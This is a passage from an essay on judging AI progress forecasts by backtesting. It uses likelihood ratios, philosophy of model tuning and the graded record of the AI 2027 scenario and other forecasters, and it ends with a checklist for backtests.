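| Model, ten-year setting | 25% | 0.8 | 44% |
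| Rival model | 50% | 0.1 | 11% |

The odds of the model against its rival have gone from even to 8 to 1, but the odds between its two settings are still even, because 0.8 / 0.8 = 1. Someone who follows only the four-year setting could easily miss this, because its probability rises from 25 to 44 per cent. The probability of the ten-year setting rises by the same amount.

The gain of 8 to 1 also depends on what other settings the model allows. If it had eight equally likely settings and the other six gave the observed past zero probability, its average probability would be 0.2, and its gain over the rival would be only 2 to 1. A good match counts for less when a model is flexible, because its probability is spread over more possible pasts.

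There may also be better models that nobody has written down. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, call these the catch-all and point out that its likelihood, the probability it gives the observed past, is very hard to estimate. Suppose the model and its rival each start with a probability of 40 per cent and the catch-all with 20 per cent. The model's final probability is 84 per cent if the catch-all's likelihood is 0.1, but 62 per cent if it is 0.8.

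### Can data used to build a model also support it?

Steele and Werndl argue that the same data can be used to choose a model's parameter values and to favour the whole model over another, either because its parameter values fit better on average or because the values that fit were more plausible to begin with. They reject the view, held by many climate scientists, that data used to tune a model cannot also raise confidence in it. They also reject the philosopher John Worrall's narrower view that data used to build a specific theory within an accepted framework support that theory but not the framework.

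A 2002 study by Harvey and Kaufmann, for example, compared climate models driven by natural and human influences with models driven by human influences alone. It used past temperatures to fit both the climate sensitivity and the aerosol forcing. The same temperatures narrowed the range of aerosol forcing and favoured the models with natural influences, which produced all the best-performing runs.

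The mistake is to count one result as two independent ones, which would turn the 8 to 1 in the example above into 64 to 1. A forecaster can do this accidentally by choosing a prior after seeing a trend and then treating the model's match with that trend as new support. Steele and Werndl compare this to a detective who suspects a rich visitor because of an expensive earring at the crime scene, and then becomes more certain because of the same earring. The remedy is to set the prior as if the data were unknown, which is hard to do honestly.

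In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest that building a theory to match known observations (accommodation) is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. The philosopher Deborah Mayo asks instead whether a test was severe, meaning that a wrong model would probably have failed it. A test on data already used to fit a model can be more severe than a test on new data.

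Suppose a forecaster fits an accelerating curve to past time horizons. Hitchcock and Sober think the fit can be respectable evidence if the forecaster used a method that penalises needless parameters. Mayo would give the fit little weight if the curve could have matched almost any rising record. Steele and Werndl would average the curve's likelihood over every parameter value that seemed plausible beforehand, then compare the result with the same average for a straight line.

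These approaches can give the curve different amounts of credit, but none helps to choose between the four-year and ten-year settings. This problem can arise without either setting being overfitted. The result had a probability of 0.8 whichever setting was right, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the test was not severe.

In a later paper, *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016), however, Steele and Werndl find that cross-validation supports parts of the usual preference for testing a model on data not used to fit it. In cross-validation, the modeller repeatedly leaves out some observations, fits the model to the rest and predicts the ones left out. But this cannot help if the future does not depend on the past in the way the model assumes. Every setting for the future is then compatible with the same past, so all the likelihood ratios are 1 and the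 held-out years are uninformative too.

### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* made many dated predictions, so its early record gives a practical test of these ideas. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65 per cent of the scenario's and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

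The overall figure combined very different results:

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80 per cent time horizon | A central run of the April 2025 model | 104% of the predicted pace |
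| 80 per cent time horizon | The mistaken curve in the published graph | 66% of the predicted pace |

Judged against the same time-horizon measurements, the forecast is slightly behind events if the prediction is the model's own run, but well ahead of them if it is the mistaken graph.

The result also depends on the choice of average. Averages across categories gave 58 to 66 per cent. Averages across individual predictions, which give more weight to categories with many predictions, gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. The scenario puts full coding automation at about the start of 2027, or 21 months after publication. Dividing 21 months by 0.58 moves that date to April 2028, while dividing by 0.84 moves it only to May 2027.

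#### A low grade with the right growth

The lowest grade that drew attention was 17 per cent, for how much AI speeds up AI software research. The blog Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast and that the 65 per cent figure had hidden it. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the grade was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how large the speed-up was when the scenario began. The speed-up's growth since then was close to what they had expected.

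As an invented example, suppose the forecasters believed in April 2025 that AI sped up research by 13 per cent, and predicted 25 per cent by the following February. They later decide that the true figures were 3 per cent in April and 15 per cent in February. The speed-up therefore rose by 12 points, as predicted. But measured from the original estimate, it rose only from 13 to 15 per cent. That is 2 of the predicted 12 points, so the forecast gets a grade of 17 per cent.

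Errors in the starting level and errors in growth affect a forecast differently, so a grader should report them separately. Lifland noted that nobody can observe this speed-up directly, so grading it partly means comparing two guesses.

#### From behind schedule to ahead of it

In August, the AI Futures Project raised the overall grade to 70–90 per cent, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged. Some of the increase may reflect different scoring, because the forecasters had dropped the late-2025 compute predictions and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss. They also recorded a clear failure, not counted in the overall grade, in the scenario's prediction that China would merge its AI projects.

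Then, in November, Lifland and colleagues judged from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. If they are right, AI's effect on research took 19 months to reach a level that the scenario predicted it would reach in 24. Someone who had applied the 65 per cent grade to every part of the scenario would have expected that level after 24 / 0.65 = 37 months, in May 2028. With the 75 per cent grade, they would have expected it in December 2027.

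The forecasters used these grades to adjust their dates, though not mechanically. In February, based on a pace of 65 per cent, they calculated that the step from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. That adjustment was sensible, but a single multiplier poorly summarises a scenario in which the pace is supposed to change.

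How much the November surprise counts against the forecasters' own model depends on how probable the alternatives made that result. If Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions gave it a probability of 3 per cent and more cautious assumptions gave it 1 per cent, the result would still favour Kokotajlo's assumptions by 3 to 1.

#### What the early grades could not test

A grade below 100 per cent was to be expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, describes the scenario as Kokotajlo's single most likely outcome but suggests reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning that reality should turn out slower about four times in five.

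Descriptions of the same record can also sound more different than they are. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, found in autumn 2025 that progress was only about a month behind, with the predictions for August essentially fulfilled by the end of September. The scenario was then six months old, so being a month behind meant that five months of predicted progress had taken six, a pace of about 83 per cent.

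The more important limitation is that the early predictions mostly cover a period in which rival views agree. Second Thoughts argued that forecasts of explosive and more gradual progress differ little until AI becomes much stronger. One commenter divided the scenario into ordinary progress until early 2027 and a sudden leap afterwards, and objected that getting the first part right does not imply the second. Lifland replied that some evidence should distinguish the views earlier. AI's effect on research is a good candidate for such evidence, so it should count for more than revenue or valuation when testing the prediction of a leap, even though it is harder to measure.

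### Which forecasters did best, and at what

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The comparison includes these forecasts for the end of 2026:

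| Forecast | Value predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, score on the mathematics test FrontierMath | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters, 80 per cent time horizon | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters, combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion a year | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |

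The largest miss was in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7 per cent.

This is good evidence that most forecasters were too cautious about benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. It is weaker evidence about who understands the causes of progress, partly because someone who always predicts rapid progress would also have done well in these 18 months. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and that many of his forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. Misses with a shared cause are not independent. If five misses each had a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour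 of a more optimistic forecaster, the combined ratio would be 32 to 1 if they were independent, but nearer 2 to 1 if all five followed from the new trend continuing.

The ranking also depends on the question. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar divide in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would reason in writing and then become agents, but he expected far more AI propaganda than there has been and an internet split along ideological lines. Nardo argues that politics and economics will increasingly determine what happens with AI, so a good record of extrapolating technical trends may be a poor guide to the next few years.

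#### Benchmarks and real work

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that even the technical successes concern the wrong quantity. He estimates that AI handles research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80 per cent success. Predictions based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure, and the AI 2027 scenario's are more than 100 times as long. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

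Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. It bases task lengths on how long generally skilled programmers take, and a specialist in the relevant field may work up to ten times as fast. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of about a factor of three at OpenAI. Another part could arise if researchers give AI messier tasks as it improves, since the real-world horizon would then grow slowly even while AI got better at any fixed set of tasks.

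Naam is right that the 104 per cent grade for time horizons does not show that AI can do research tasks of the same length. But AI could still have a large effect on research even if its horizon at 80 per cent success is short. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, AI completes it 46 per cent of the time, and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the check catches every failure, trying AI first takes 20 + 0.54 × 180 = 117 minutes on average, which makes the researcher about 1.5 times as fast.

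A forecast of how fast AI will improve therefore needs a test against research output. METR's acceleration estimate comes closer to this than task lengths do, but the cause of the acceleration is open to dispute. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If this explanation and a rival one make the acceleration equally probable, observing it does not favour either.

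### Whether a flawed model is better than intuition

Critics such as titotal object to people making life decisions with models that lack strong theory or a good empirical record. The AI Futures Project answers in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that the alternative is intuition alone, and that intuition combined with a model is better. It compares its work to war games about Taiwan, which can help officials prepare without predicting how a war would go. It also argues that people cannot avoid taking a view, since someone who goes to law school as if AI did not matter is implicitly betting that its largest effects are far away.

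The strongest support for this defence is that other people can find and correct mistakes in a written model in a way they cannot with a hunch. Corrections to the AI 2027 model lowered its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 per cent. A model also gives predictions about earlier events, such as the speed-up from AI this year, so its owners can learn that it is wrong before the main date.

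However, the record does not show that models give better dates than intuition. The old model's estimate for the superhuman coder was December 2028, and Lifland moved his own to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate, but by November he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027. If that is right, his intuitive correction went the wrong way, though the newer model did badly too.

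So the defence justifies building and publishing such models, but not relying on one model's median date. It is more useful to check whether a decision would change across the forecasts that fit the record. A person who would avoid a long degree at a 30 per cent chance of a superhuman coder by 2027 would also avoid it at 55 per cent, so the bug would not have mattered to them. It would have reversed the decision of someone whose threshold is 40 per cent.

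### A checklist for backtests

These checks apply both to reporting a backtest and to reading someone else's:

| Check | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Separate the data used for fitting, the data seen while designing the model and the results that came later | Counting the same evidence twice |
| Report how many models and test periods the forecaster tried | A lucky pass among many attempts |
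| Give the probability of the result under each well-fitting setting and under at least one rival | A pass that does not favour the forecast |
| Run the forecast from every setting that fits acceptably | A trade-off that changes the forecast |
| Compare how far the drivers diverged in the test with how far they will diverge in the forecast | A test confined to the old regime |
| Compare the errors with those of a simple trend | Extra drivers that add no accuracy |
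| Grade the components separately, and starting levels separately from growth | Errors that cancel in the total |
| Keep the same predictions and averaging method from one grade to the next | An improvement caused by new scoring |
| Check that the test measures what the forecast is about | Benchmark success mistaken for success at real work |
| State the conditions of the forecast, such as no deliberate slowdown | A miss excused afterwards, or blamed on the wrong cause |
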